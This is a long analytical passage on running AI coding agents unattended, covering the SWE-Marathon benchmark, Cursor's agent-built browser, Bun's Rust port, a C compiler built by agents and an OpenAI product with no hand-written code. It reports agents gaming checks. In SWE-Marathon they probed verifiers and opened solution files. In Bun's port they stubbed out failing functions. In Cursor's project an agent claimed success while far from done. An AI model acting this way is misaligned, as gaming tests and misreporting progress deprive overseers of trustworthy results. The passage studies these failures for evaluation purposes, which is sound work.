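Suppose an imperfect verifier accepts every correct result but also 10% of wrong ones, and the system stops at the first accepted result or after five attempts. It ends with a correct result 73% of the time, an accepted wrong result (an escaped error) 17% of the time, and no accepted result 10% of the time. Allowing more attempts would reduce the share of runs that produce nothing, but about one in five accepted results would still be wrong.

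An agent's attempts at the same task aren't independent. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its 50% horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would solve 97% of the tasks. With METR's pattern, five attempts would solve at most about two thirds, because retrying a task the model can't do adds cost without solving it.

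An always-running agent's later runs also depend on its earlier ones, because an old mistake in its notes can spoil later work. The calculation for 100 steps then applies to a chain of steps much longer than one night's run.

### SWE-Marathon

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much larger pieces of work. It has 20 tasks that experts estimated would take a person 40 to 400 hours. In one, the agent writes a compiler for the C programming language, and 896 tests compare its behaviour with that of an established compiler. In another, the agent builds a chat service like Slack. Other tasks include training a small language model and speeding up code for a specialised chip.

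Each task comes with instructions, a prepared machine and a time limit of two to ten hours, though the agent doesn't know the limit. Most tasks include tests that the agent can run as it works. The final result must then pass stricter, hidden tests. Ordinary tests can't measure whether a chat service is pleasant to use, so another agent uses the finished product and scores its interface. The product must pass both the tests and this review.

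Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks. The runs used a mean of 27.2 million tokens, with a median of 7.6 million and a maximum of 877 million. The June 2026 results include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but predate GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so current agents would probably score higher.

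The models' own output made up about 0.5% of the tokens used. Almost all the rest was the same growing transcript, sent again at every step. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Some agents got stuck, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. A spending cap is therefore useful while the owner is asleep, even if it sometimes cuts off a run that would have succeeded.

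The median number of tokens used also depends on the harness, and could differ by as much as 12 times between harnesses running the same model. Buyers who compare only model prices will therefore miss much of the difference in running costs.

A closer study of 526 failed runs found that 42% ended in code that didn't work, 31% ran out of time, and in about 8% the agent stopped too early. In 524 of the runs, there were signs that better testing might have exposed the fault before the agent submitted its work. In the calculation above, this corresponds to a low repair rate. GPT-5.5 classified the failures from the transcripts, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

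Agents also tried to cheat. In 13.8% of runs, they took at least one step towards reward hacking, such as probing the verifier or opening a file that contained the solution. In 10.2%, the work they submitted contained a clear attempt to get around the checks. Such attempts appeared in 26% of GPT-5.5's runs, compared with 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. None of the 132 attempts that Desai and colleagues identified earned a passing score. The true counts may be higher, because the study could detect only cheating that left traces in the transcript or set off an alarm.

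That success took a lot of preparation. Before each task was accepted, an agent searched for ways to cheat, and the task was revised if it found one. Internet access was blocked where agents might download a solution, and a person gave final approval to each task. Few companies take such care over the tests for an internal tool, so the same attempts to cheat might well succeed there.

Using an agent looks economical if tests to check its work already exist. Desai and colleagues warn that a single run can cost hundreds of dollars. If a run costs $200 and three in ten succeed, a working result costs about $670 on average. An engineer paid $100 an hour would cost at least $4,000 for the shortest task. But somebody has to write and secure the tests, and for this benchmark people also wrote a complete solution to each task. A company that already had a solution would seldom need the agent, except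 to rewrite an existing program, with the old version as the reference.

### Research with a score and without one

Agents can do research well without supervision when each attempt is short and easy to judge. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a small program in which an agent tries to improve the code that trains a language model. The agent changes the code and trains a model for five minutes. The program then measures how well that model predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

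An agent running five-minute experiments could fit up to 96 into an eight-hour night. Unlike the 100 steps in the earlier calculation, most of these experiments can fail without spoiling the result. A bad idea uses five minutes of computing, and the next experiment starts from the last good version. The owner can look at only the final score and the few changes that were kept.

A change that improves the score may still be useless. Training results vary by chance, so if 5% of useless changes scored better, an agent that tried 96 useless changes overnight would keep about five of them. An agent that tries enough variations may also find one that suits a five-minute run or that particular test text but doesn't improve a larger model. The owner can check by running the changes the agent kept again, on new text and for longer, which is much less work than reviewing all 96 experiments.

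Inventing a new training method would be harder to leave to an unsupervised agent. The agent could run experiments here too, but many small improvements to a score do not necessarily add up to a new method. Somebody has to decide which idea to spend more money on, and a five-minute test may reject an idea that only works after further development. METR's update found that agents are weak at this kind of judgment.

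The agent's report on its own work would also be hard to check. A company that wants a method nobody has invented yet has no known method to compare the agent's work against, so its researchers would have to review the experiments, and perhaps repeat some, before they could trust the report.

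## A browser built without supervision and a rewrite checked by existing tests

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, published a web browser that hundreds of agents had written on their own in about a week. In May the engineer Jarred Sumner used up to 64 agents at a time to translate Bun, a popular programming tool, from one language to another in 11 days. Each project produced more than a million lines of code. The browser displayed real web pages, though with visible faults, and Cursor never intended anyone to use it. The new Bun was running in a commercial product within five weeks of Sumner merging it. Sumner's agents could check their work against tens of thousands of existing tests, while Cursor's agents relied mainly on written specifications, pictures of pages and the compiler.

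### Organising hundreds of agents

Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran Cursor's experiment, started it as a side project in about November 2025. A browser is a very large program, but public specifications describe what it should do and anyone can see whether a page looks right, as Lin explained in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). Cursor used the browser as a test case to study the harness that coordinates the agents.

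In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes having a single Claude Opus 4.5 agent write a plan and repeatedly telling it to continue. The agent lost track of the work and often reported success when it was far from finished.

Lin then tried many agents of equal rank, with a shared file that listed each agent's task. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, so two agents couldn't claim the same one. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the January announcement, 20 agents got only as much done as two or three. Lin replaced the locks with a rule that rejected a change only if the file had been altered since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts.

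Giving the agents separate roles worked better. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to start another. The announcement presents this as the system that built the browser, but Lin's later account describes further revisions. When the plan was fixed in advance, the system had to wait for its slowest worker. Lin next combined planning and management in one agent, but it had so many duties that it stopped launching workers and declared the project finished too early. In the final design, a main planner divides the project among subplanners. Each worker edits its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task.

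Lin removed the judge to keep the system simple. Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged every worker's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The system became faster, but no agent was left to check each change against the whole product before it was merged.

At its peak, the system ran about 2,000 agents at once and made roughly 1,000 commits an hour. Lin could stop a run but not redirect it, so the week-long run was unattended. Lin still guided the project as a whole by rewriting the instructions between runs. Early instructions, for example, had led agents to focus on obscure features of the specifications, and the agents paid little attention to speed until Lin imposed time limits.

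Lin also let agents commit code that didn't work. When every commit had to be perfect, one small error held up all the agents, and many of them rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin reported that the error rate stayed low and steady under the looser rule. Lin suggested an agent could clean up a separate copy of the code before each release. The code Cursor published in January was not yet that clean.

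### The dispute over the browser

On 14 January Cursor announced that the agents had written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Two days later a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser's source code into a program that can run, but the attempt stopped with 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), the developer reported that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly and that recent pull requests had been merged while automated tests were failing. Cursor had also given no instructions for building the browser. Embedding-shapes did not accuse the company of lying, since the announcement never stated that the browser worked, but complained that its wording and pictures would lead readers to think so.

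Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, had gone further on social media, describing three million lines of code and a "from-scratch" engine with its own system for running JavaScript, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He also wrote that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

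The three million lines included a lot that the agents had not written for the browser. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, put the total at 3.16 million lines of Rust, including other people's code, test files, the agents' notes and generated documentation. The engine also relied on existing software, using Mozilla's Servo engine for some of its work and the Taffy library for page layout. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, because other agents had not finished the new one. Lin conceded that the agents should perhaps have written some of these parts themselves, blamed the instructions for leaving this open, and banned certain libraries in a later run.

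By 19 January Cursor had repaired the build and added instructions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, followed them and got a working browser, which he described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison was impressed and took such faults as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine. Lin later showed him Wikipedia and CNN pages that were slow but usable. JavaScript, which many websites depend on, was off because an agent had disabled the unfinished JavaScript engine.

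Lin responded to the criticism by saying that Cursor had not meant outsiders to use the browser and had expected imperfections. That is a reasonable defence of a research project, but it does not justify Truell's description of the engine.

The code would also be difficult to develop further. Buntz quotes Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, calling the browser's code "a tangle of spaghetti". Software Improvement Group, a firm that rates code, gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability. The rating appears to cover all 3.16 million lines, so code that the agents didn't write may have affected it.

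### One engineer and one agent

Embedding-shape then built a much smaller browser with a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. The developer allowed three days and no outside Rust libraries, and the browser had to run on Linux, Windows and macOS. The result had about 20,000 lines of code, roughly 14,000 of them for the engine and Linux support (embedding-shape, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*). Willison tried this browser too and reported that it displayed his blog correctly apart from a missing image (*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison, 2026).

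Willison put Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many as the smaller project. The comparison favors the smaller project because Cursor's agents attempted much more, including a JavaScript engine. But that engine was switched off, so some of the extra code did nothing for a person viewing a page. The smaller project also had an engineer who had already studied what went wrong at Cursor and who directed the agent for three days. The comparison suggests that a few days of skilled direction can replace a great deal of unattended work, at least for a basic browser.

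Cursor's announcement also described work on its own product. Over more than three weeks, agents replaced the user-interface library Solid with another, React, adding 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. The new code passed the automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. Another agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor merged that change and expected to release it soon. Both jobs started from a working product, so the results could be compared with the existing version.

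### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and it crashed and leaked memory. Rust's compiler catches many of the mistakes that cause these problems before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for bug fixes or new features, so the team would never have done it.

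Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. His account therefore comes from inside the company that sells the model.

Before any agent translated code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a second document. Sumner read both documents, then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files.

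For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, the agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute. None of this code worked yet, and the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. The work of fixing them was divided among 64 agents, who finished it before starting on the tests.

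Bun's tests were well suited to a translation because the team had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. Willison noted in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that they worked like a conformance suite, a set of tests that any correct version of a program has to pass. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million individual checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first complete round of testing.

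Sumner merged the translation on 14 May, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running. He had reason to check, because when he had asked the agents to make the code compile, they had replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and written long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours.

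For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents, read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. For example, agents sharing a copy of the code at first hid or erased each other's work, so he banned the commands that caused it. The project as a whole had a human on the loop, although the agents worked at all hours and made 306 commits between 2 and 3 a.m. on 6 May.

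The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The three engineer-years Sumner estimated would cost $600,000 if an engineer costs $200,000 a year. But the team would not have done the work by hand, so only part of the difference is a real saving. A better test is whether a more stable Bun was worth $165,000 plus Sumner's time and the work that followed the merge.

### What Bun's tests missed

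By July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. One came from a line that checked a condition and also did some necessary work. Zig runs such a line in every build of the program, but Rust's equivalent leaves it out of the build that users receive, so the work was skipped. As a result, a feature that refreshes web pages during development worked in the developers' test builds but failed for some users.

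Another regression came from a placeholder value that nobody replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Nineteen escaped errors is few for a million lines of new code, though that includes only the ones people found.

After the merge, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of security review with Claude and set up fuzzing, in which a program feeds unusual inputs to Bun around the clock. Whenever the fuzzer finds a bug, it sends the bug to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix for people to review. This is an always-running agent by this report's definition, and it leaves people little to check, since there had been only about 15 pull requests after 100 billion trials.

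Claude Code began using the new Bun on 17 June and started about 10% faster on Linux. In July, Willison (2026) reported a check confirming that Claude Code contained the new version. As of 19 July, other users could still get it only as a test version. By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, Bun ended up using 609 MB of memory instead of 6,745 MB. The team made some of these improvements after the merge, so not all of them came from the 11-day run.

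### GitHub's gradual rewrite

Programmers have long considered it a mistake to rewrite a working product, because it takes a lot of effort and gives users little. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed this, and lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord and GitHub. GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says a rewrite of that size was impractical before agents.

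Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once to avoid writing temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub accepted that extra work and replaced its Copilot runtime piece by piece, which took about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub kept releasing new versions to users throughout. Replacing software in pieces makes a fault more likely to show up soon after a limited change, when it is easier to trace.

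The work went through 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. If those requests covered all the new code, they averaged at least 6,250 lines each. Few people could read that much closely, so the reviewers probably relied heavily on the tests.

*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) critically examines headlines that credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. One engineer drove most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The $120,000 excludes wages. At $200,000 a year, 14.5 weeks of one engineer's time would add about $56,000, not counting the reviewers' hours.

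### A compiler tested against another compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave agents much more independence. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini), published in February 2026, describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a C compiler. Whenever an agent finished a session, the harness started another. The nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after it, and if two agents chose the same task, the second had to pick another. Locks like these had failed for Cursor's agents, but those agents had all been competing for a single file.

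At first each agent could work on a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, the agents moved on to real programs and eventually to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They got stuck on the kernel because it was one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with the new compiler. A working kernel meant the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, the harness could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again to narrow down the fault. If each trial halves the number of suspect files, finding one bad file among 1,000 takes about 10 trials. Because the agents had different sets of files, they could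 find and fix different bugs at the same time. Some failures appeared only when two particular files were combined, so a further search for such pairs was necessary.

The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build Linux for three processor families. The "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate. Carlini did not approve the agents' steps, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of their working environment. He watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks on every commit.

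The compiler also had important gaps. It could not produce small enough code for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it called GCC for that stage. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with all optimisations switched off. Carlini calls the compiler a test of the model's abilities and says it is not yet a replacement for a real compiler. Chris Lattner, who has created several well-known compilers and languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. He concluded that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important (Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*).

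### Why the old program matters

| Project | New code | Time | Token cost | Main checks available to the agents | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Over 1 million lines | About a week for the longest run | Not published | Specifications, screenshots, the Rust compiler | Research |
| Bun | About 1 million lines | 11 days | $165,000 | The old version's tests | In Claude Code from June |
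| GitHub's Copilot software | Over 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | Automated tests | In releases throughout |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | Two weeks | $20,000 | Test suites and GCC | Research |

Running costs explain little about which results people used. Tokens cost about 16 cents per new line for Bun, 15 cents for GitHub and 20 cents for the compiler. Cursor has not published its costs, but Lin mentions trillions of tokens. At the Bun project's average price per token, each trillion would cost about $2.1 million. This is a rough estimate, since Cursor mostly used OpenAI's models and probably paid different rates.

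The projects differed more in how easily a machine could check whether a result was correct. Anyone can check a port by giving the old and new programs the same input and comparing the outputs. Nobody has to decide what the correct output is, so the comparison can run all night. A new product, such as the one OpenAI built with no hand-written code, has no earlier version to compare with, so people have to decide what it should do, turn those decisions into tests, and revise both when the results disappoint them.

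A browser falls somewhere in between. Its specifications are detailed, and Willison had predicted that existing conformance suites would be the "cheat code" for building one with AI. Cursor gave its agents the specifications and had them compare screenshots with correct examples, but the agents still had to interpret the specifications. The harness also let them commit code that failed even basic checks, so those checks did not protect the main version of the browser. Sumner, by contrast, merged the Bun rewrite only after every test passed.

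The cases do not isolate the effect of the tests. Sumner supervised his agents closely and had a newer model than Cursor did, either of which could explain some of his success. Carlini's compiler is a closer comparison with the browser, because agents built both from scratch in early 2026 with little supervision. The compiler could build Linux, whereas the browser couldn't be compiled when Cursor announced it. But those two projects also used different models, and the compiler was a much smaller program.

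A port also inherits its design from the original program. Sumner kept the structure of the Zig code so that his team could still understand the program, and Bun's developers could read the two versions side by side. Cursor's agents, however, had to design a browser as they built it. The structure of their first version turned out to be unable to support a full browser, and Lin blamed the original specification. Tests of individual features would probably not expose such a problem until much of the code had to be replaced.

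An exact standard for checking the result doesn't make the result useful. Carlini had an excellent reference in GCC, but few people would have a reason to switch from GCC because it already does the job better. Bun's users gained from the port because the new version behaved like the old one while using less memory and crashing less. Sumner judged before the run started that the port would be worthwhile, which Bun's 60,000 tests could not have determined.

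As with SWE-Marathon, the token bill leaves out the cost of writing the tests, which Bun's team already had. A company with few tests would first have to record what its old program does. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a tool for Claude Code that automates part of this. The tool extracts rules from the old program, waits for a person to approve a plan, and compares the old and new versions on identical inputs. It also plants defects in the code to see whether the tests catch them. If the tests miss many of these defects, passing the tests is weak evidence that the new program is right.

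## An OpenAI product with no hand-written code

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI opened an empty repository and agreed that nobody would write code for it by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the product, its tests, documentation and release scripts. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, some of them daily. The engineer who set the rule described the work in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). Unlike Bun's agents, which could check a translation against tests that people already trusted, Codex wrote both the code and the tests for a new product. Even so, the team stopped requiring a person to review changes before merging them.

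### A million lines in five months

The product is a desktop application. *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) calls it an internal productivity tool, and *Zero Human-Written Code* (ZenML, 2026) describes it as an agent that analyses data. Some testers outside OpenAI also had an early version.

Three engineers started the project, and the team had seven by February. They merged about 1,500 pull requests, or about 14 per working day. Lopopolo puts the rate at 3.5 per engineer per day, which fits an average team of four. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, he said the rate rose to between 5 and 10 per engineer per day in January, after the team switched to a newer model.

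Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports a much steeper rise, from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week. The starting figure is almost certainly a daily one, because even seven engineers merging 3.5 a week would have reached only about 540 in five months. If 70 a week is right, the rate rose fourfold, from 3.5 to 14 a day, not twentyfold.

Lopopolo's team estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. He doesn't explain how they made the estimate, and nobody built the product by hand for comparison. Four engineers worked for five months, or 20 engineer-months, so the estimate implies that writing the code by hand would have taken about 17 engineer-years. But people would probably have written less code for the same product. For example, Codex sometimes rewrote parts of public libraries because agents could inspect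 and change their own version more easily.

The estimate may also leave out a slow start. Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half he worked ten times slower than he would have by hand. If those weeks fell within the five months, the agents must have been about 14 times as fast as people for the rest for the estimate to hold. Tessl dates the ban on hand-written code to June 2025, two months before the first commit, so the slow weeks may have come before the five months began.

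By April, Lopopolo was using about a billion tokens a day, which Latent Space prices at $2,000 to $3,000. That would pay for about three or four engineers at $200,000 a year each. OpenAI makes the models and doesn't pay list prices, but a company copying the method would. Lopopolo guessed in a London talk, *Harness Engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), that a third of the tokens went on planning and documentation, a third on writing code, and a third on the automated checks that run on proposed changes. At list prices, those checks would cost $700 to $1,000 a day.

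### How human review faded out

Lopopolo's own accounts show that people reviewed code at first, although ZenML lists "zero human code reviews" as one of the team's two core rules. In London he said that pull requests had stayed open too long waiting for a person, and that the engineers' changes conflicted with one another in the meantime. According to Tessl, changes began to arrive faster than people could review them when the third engineer joined.

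By February human review was optional, and agents did nearly all the reviewing. By April most of the remaining human review happened after the code was merged. The requirement for human review therefore seems to have lapsed gradually over the autumn and winter.

If each review takes 15 minutes, an engineer who produces 3.5 changes a day creates about 50 minutes of reviewing a day, and one who produces 14 creates three and a half hours.

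People still review some of the code, despite the "0% human review" in Latent Space's headline. In the same interview, Lopopolo says agents pass some pull requests to a person, who accepts them or sends them back. He also reads a sample of the merged code to find out what the agents are struggling with.

### The checks that replaced it

The team turned the reviewers' repeated complaints into written rules and automatic checks. Lopopolo's example is a network request with no timeout, which can leave a program waiting indefinitely for a reply. An engineer who gets an alert about one would normally fix only that request. Lopopolo also has Codex add a rule requiring timeouts to the project's reliability documentation. A linter, a program that inspects code without running it, can then reject every request that lacks one.

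The documentation is in the repository because Codex can't see decisions that engineers make in chat threads. The team first tried one large instruction file, but it took up context the agent needed for the task and filled up with outdated rules. A file of about 100 lines now directs the agent to separate documents on topics such as design, security and current plans. These documents prevent mistakes that come from not knowing what the team has decided. Outdated documents could cause the same mistakes, so an agent regularly looks for pages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

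Linters and structural tests enforce the architecture. Each area of the product has the same layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Other rules limit files to 350 lines and require standard names. These tools catch code that is in the wrong place, duplicates a shared function or skips a required safeguard, but they can't check whether the code does what the user wanted. Their error messages explain the remedy, so the agent can often correct the code without asking anyone.

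Codex tests each change by running it in a separate copy of the application. It clicks through the screens, takes screenshots, and reads the logs and performance measurements. This can expose crashes, broken buttons and slow pages. An engineer can ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether it does. When it fixes a bug, it records one video of the failure and another of the repaired version. Single runs often last more than six hours, and many happen while the engineers sleep.

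An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably test for the wrong result. In the invoice example, a video would show the export working but might not show that O'Brien had become OBrien. When the team began releasing the application, the agents also had no tools or instructions for downloading the final build and trying its main features.

Reviewer agents look for problems that are hard to express as a fixed rule, such as an interface that other code could easily misuse. The agent that wrote the change reviews it first. Specialised agents then review it as, for example, a security or reliability engineer would, using the team's documents as their standard. Early on, the writing agent tried to satisfy every comment, and some changes never reached an acceptable state. So the team told reviewers to favour merging and leave out minor complaints, and allowed the writing agent to postpone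 or reject feedback.

Sumner had told the reviewing agents on Bun to assume the code was wrong. Lopopolo's instruction saves time but probably lets more mistakes through, and without a trusted set of older tests, those mistakes are less likely to be caught later. Reviewing agents that use the same model and documents as the agent that wrote the code may also share its misunderstandings. In September the head of Codex said that every pull request at OpenAI now gets an AI security scan, which can block the merge (龙, *Codex主管Tibo*).

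Scheduled clean-up deals with faults that are harmless individually. Agents copy the patterns they find in a repository, including the bad ones, so poor code spreads. At first, the engineers spent every Friday removing it and looking for ways to stop it from coming back. They then wrote down general principles, and agents now regularly search the code for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in under a minute. According to Tessl, the reviewer gives each one a thumbs up or down, and the agents read those ratings before their next search.

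### Where the human work went

The engineers decided which features mattered, turned users' complaints into acceptance criteria, and judged the results. When Codex failed at something, they looked for a missing tool, rule or document and had Codex add it. Lopopolo told Tessl that he used to spend 50% to 70% of his time producing code. He now divides his time roughly equally among difficult redesigns and new ideas, conversations with customers, and scheduling and staffing.

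People also moved some of their reviewing to the planning stage. Lopopolo warned his London audience that approving a plan without reading it can give an agent instructions that nobody wants followed. He advised teams that use plans to have a person read every line before the agents start. ZenML reports that his team did this for complex plans covering weeks of work. A mistake in such a plan could affect dozens of pull requests, so an hour spent reviewing it may prevent more errors than an hour spent reviewing finished code.

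The harness needed continual maintenance. A new version of the model was less likely to wait for slow commands, so the team spent a week rebuilding its tools until the application compiled in under a minute. The engineers also had to work to keep track of a codebase none of them had written. They held a 45-minute meeting every day, partly to tell one another what had changed. Even so, Lopopolo didn't notice for about three weeks that a colleague had replaced the software connecting Codex to the application.

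Supervising the agents directly became tiring as well. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found that most people could manage three to five Codex sessions before forgetting which one was doing what. The team therefore built Symphony, which watches a list of tasks, starts an agent for each open one and restarts any that crash. Agents can also add tasks, which people assess and schedule. With Symphony, Codex became an always-running agent, and people mostly saw finished results.

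Merged pull requests rose sixfold on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks. That figure leaves out the other teams, and a merged change is not necessarily useful. The engineers could also no longer correct an agent partway through, and Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge that some results missed the goal completely. A reviewer can reject a result and have Symphony start again, which uses more tokens but little of the reviewer's time. Ambiguous problems still need an engineer working with Codex directly. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he steps in most often on the hardest redesigns and on turning a new product idea into a first version.

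### Whether anyone was still in the loop

Many of the runs and many of the merges were unattended, but releases were not. A person decided when to prepare each new version and had to approve a brief test of the main features before users received it. A mistake could therefore enter the main codebase unseen, but it could not reach users without this check. People also chose nearly all the work.

This arrangement did produce something of value. Employees who return to a tool every day presumably find it useful, and their use is better evidence of value than a million lines of code. The amount of value is harder to judge because Lopopolo doesn't report what the tool saved its users or what they would have used instead. The result supports the claim that a team can stop reading most of its code before merging and still make software that people use, if it puts a lot of work into other checks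 and keeps control of releases. That claim is narrower than the headline.

Lopopolo defends the loose merging rules by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that the same rules would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly. The argument works for a misplaced button in an internal application, which an agent can repair the same afternoon, but not for a mistake that leaks private data or sends money to the wrong account, since a quick repair to the code won't undo the damage. Lopopolo confirmed to Latent Space that his team was not building infrastructure that has to run almost without interruption.

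Several other conditions favoured the experiment. The engineers started with an empty repository and could arrange everything to suit Codex. They had no internal limits on how much they used the models, and they worked closely with Codex's developers. Their first users were colleagues, who could easily report faults. Lopopolo cautions that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment, and says nobody knows how well the design of such a codebase will hold up over years.

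His employer also sells Codex, all the figures come from the team that did the work, and none of them measures quality. A published defect rate would help most, because without one outsiders can't tell whether the automated checks catch as many errors as human reviewers would have, or whether the team found it less work to fix errors later.

### Criticism and a second team

Six days after Lopopolo's article came out, Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks responded with *Harness Engineering* (2026) on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website. She found the techniques promising but noted that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. Her main objection was that the measures all concern the code's internal quality, and she saw no verification of what the software does.

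That is a little too strong, since Lopopolo describes agents operating the application and reproducing bugs. But most of the detail in his article is about structure and documentation, and code can follow every architectural rule and still calculate an invoice incorrectly. He gives no evidence of how often features that passed the agents' checks turned out to be wrong.

Böckeler also doubted that older software could adopt the method. She compared it to running an automated code checker for the first time on a program that has never had one, and being overwhelmed by alerts. Most companies have such software, so they would have to clean it up before they could save any time on review. Her longer article in April, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), treats a harness as a way to build enough confidence in agents to supervise them less. In her view, a good harness directs people's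 attention to where it matters most, and doesn't necessarily aim to remove them.

By November a second OpenAI team had used a similar approach on a commercial product. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by Brian Yang, whose team built the advertising product for ChatGPT with Codex and no human-written code. According to the headline, it is a "$100M product" built in six weeks. The team still reviewed pull requests, but in batches, and it used several layers of tests and isolated machines for the agents. Yang said the team had run into poor code and unsafe actions by agents, and he advised other companies to adopt the method gradually. His case weakens the objection that the approach suits only internal tools, though both teams work for the company that makes Codex.

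## A shop run by an AI agent

A shop's profit or loss is easier to measure than the value of a coding agent's work. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents work alone, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, but by December a better-equipped version rarely had a losing week. Andon Labs later had agents run a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and both were still losing money in September 2026.

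### Tungsten cubes below cost

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, reported in June 2025, was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. For about a month, an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to its customers, Anthropic employees, over Slack. It kept notes on things like its cash balance because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

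People did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge, and the agent's instructions set an hourly fee for their labour. The staff also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so its emails never reached a real supplier. But the agent set prices and discounts without anyone's approval, and its losses came from those decisions.

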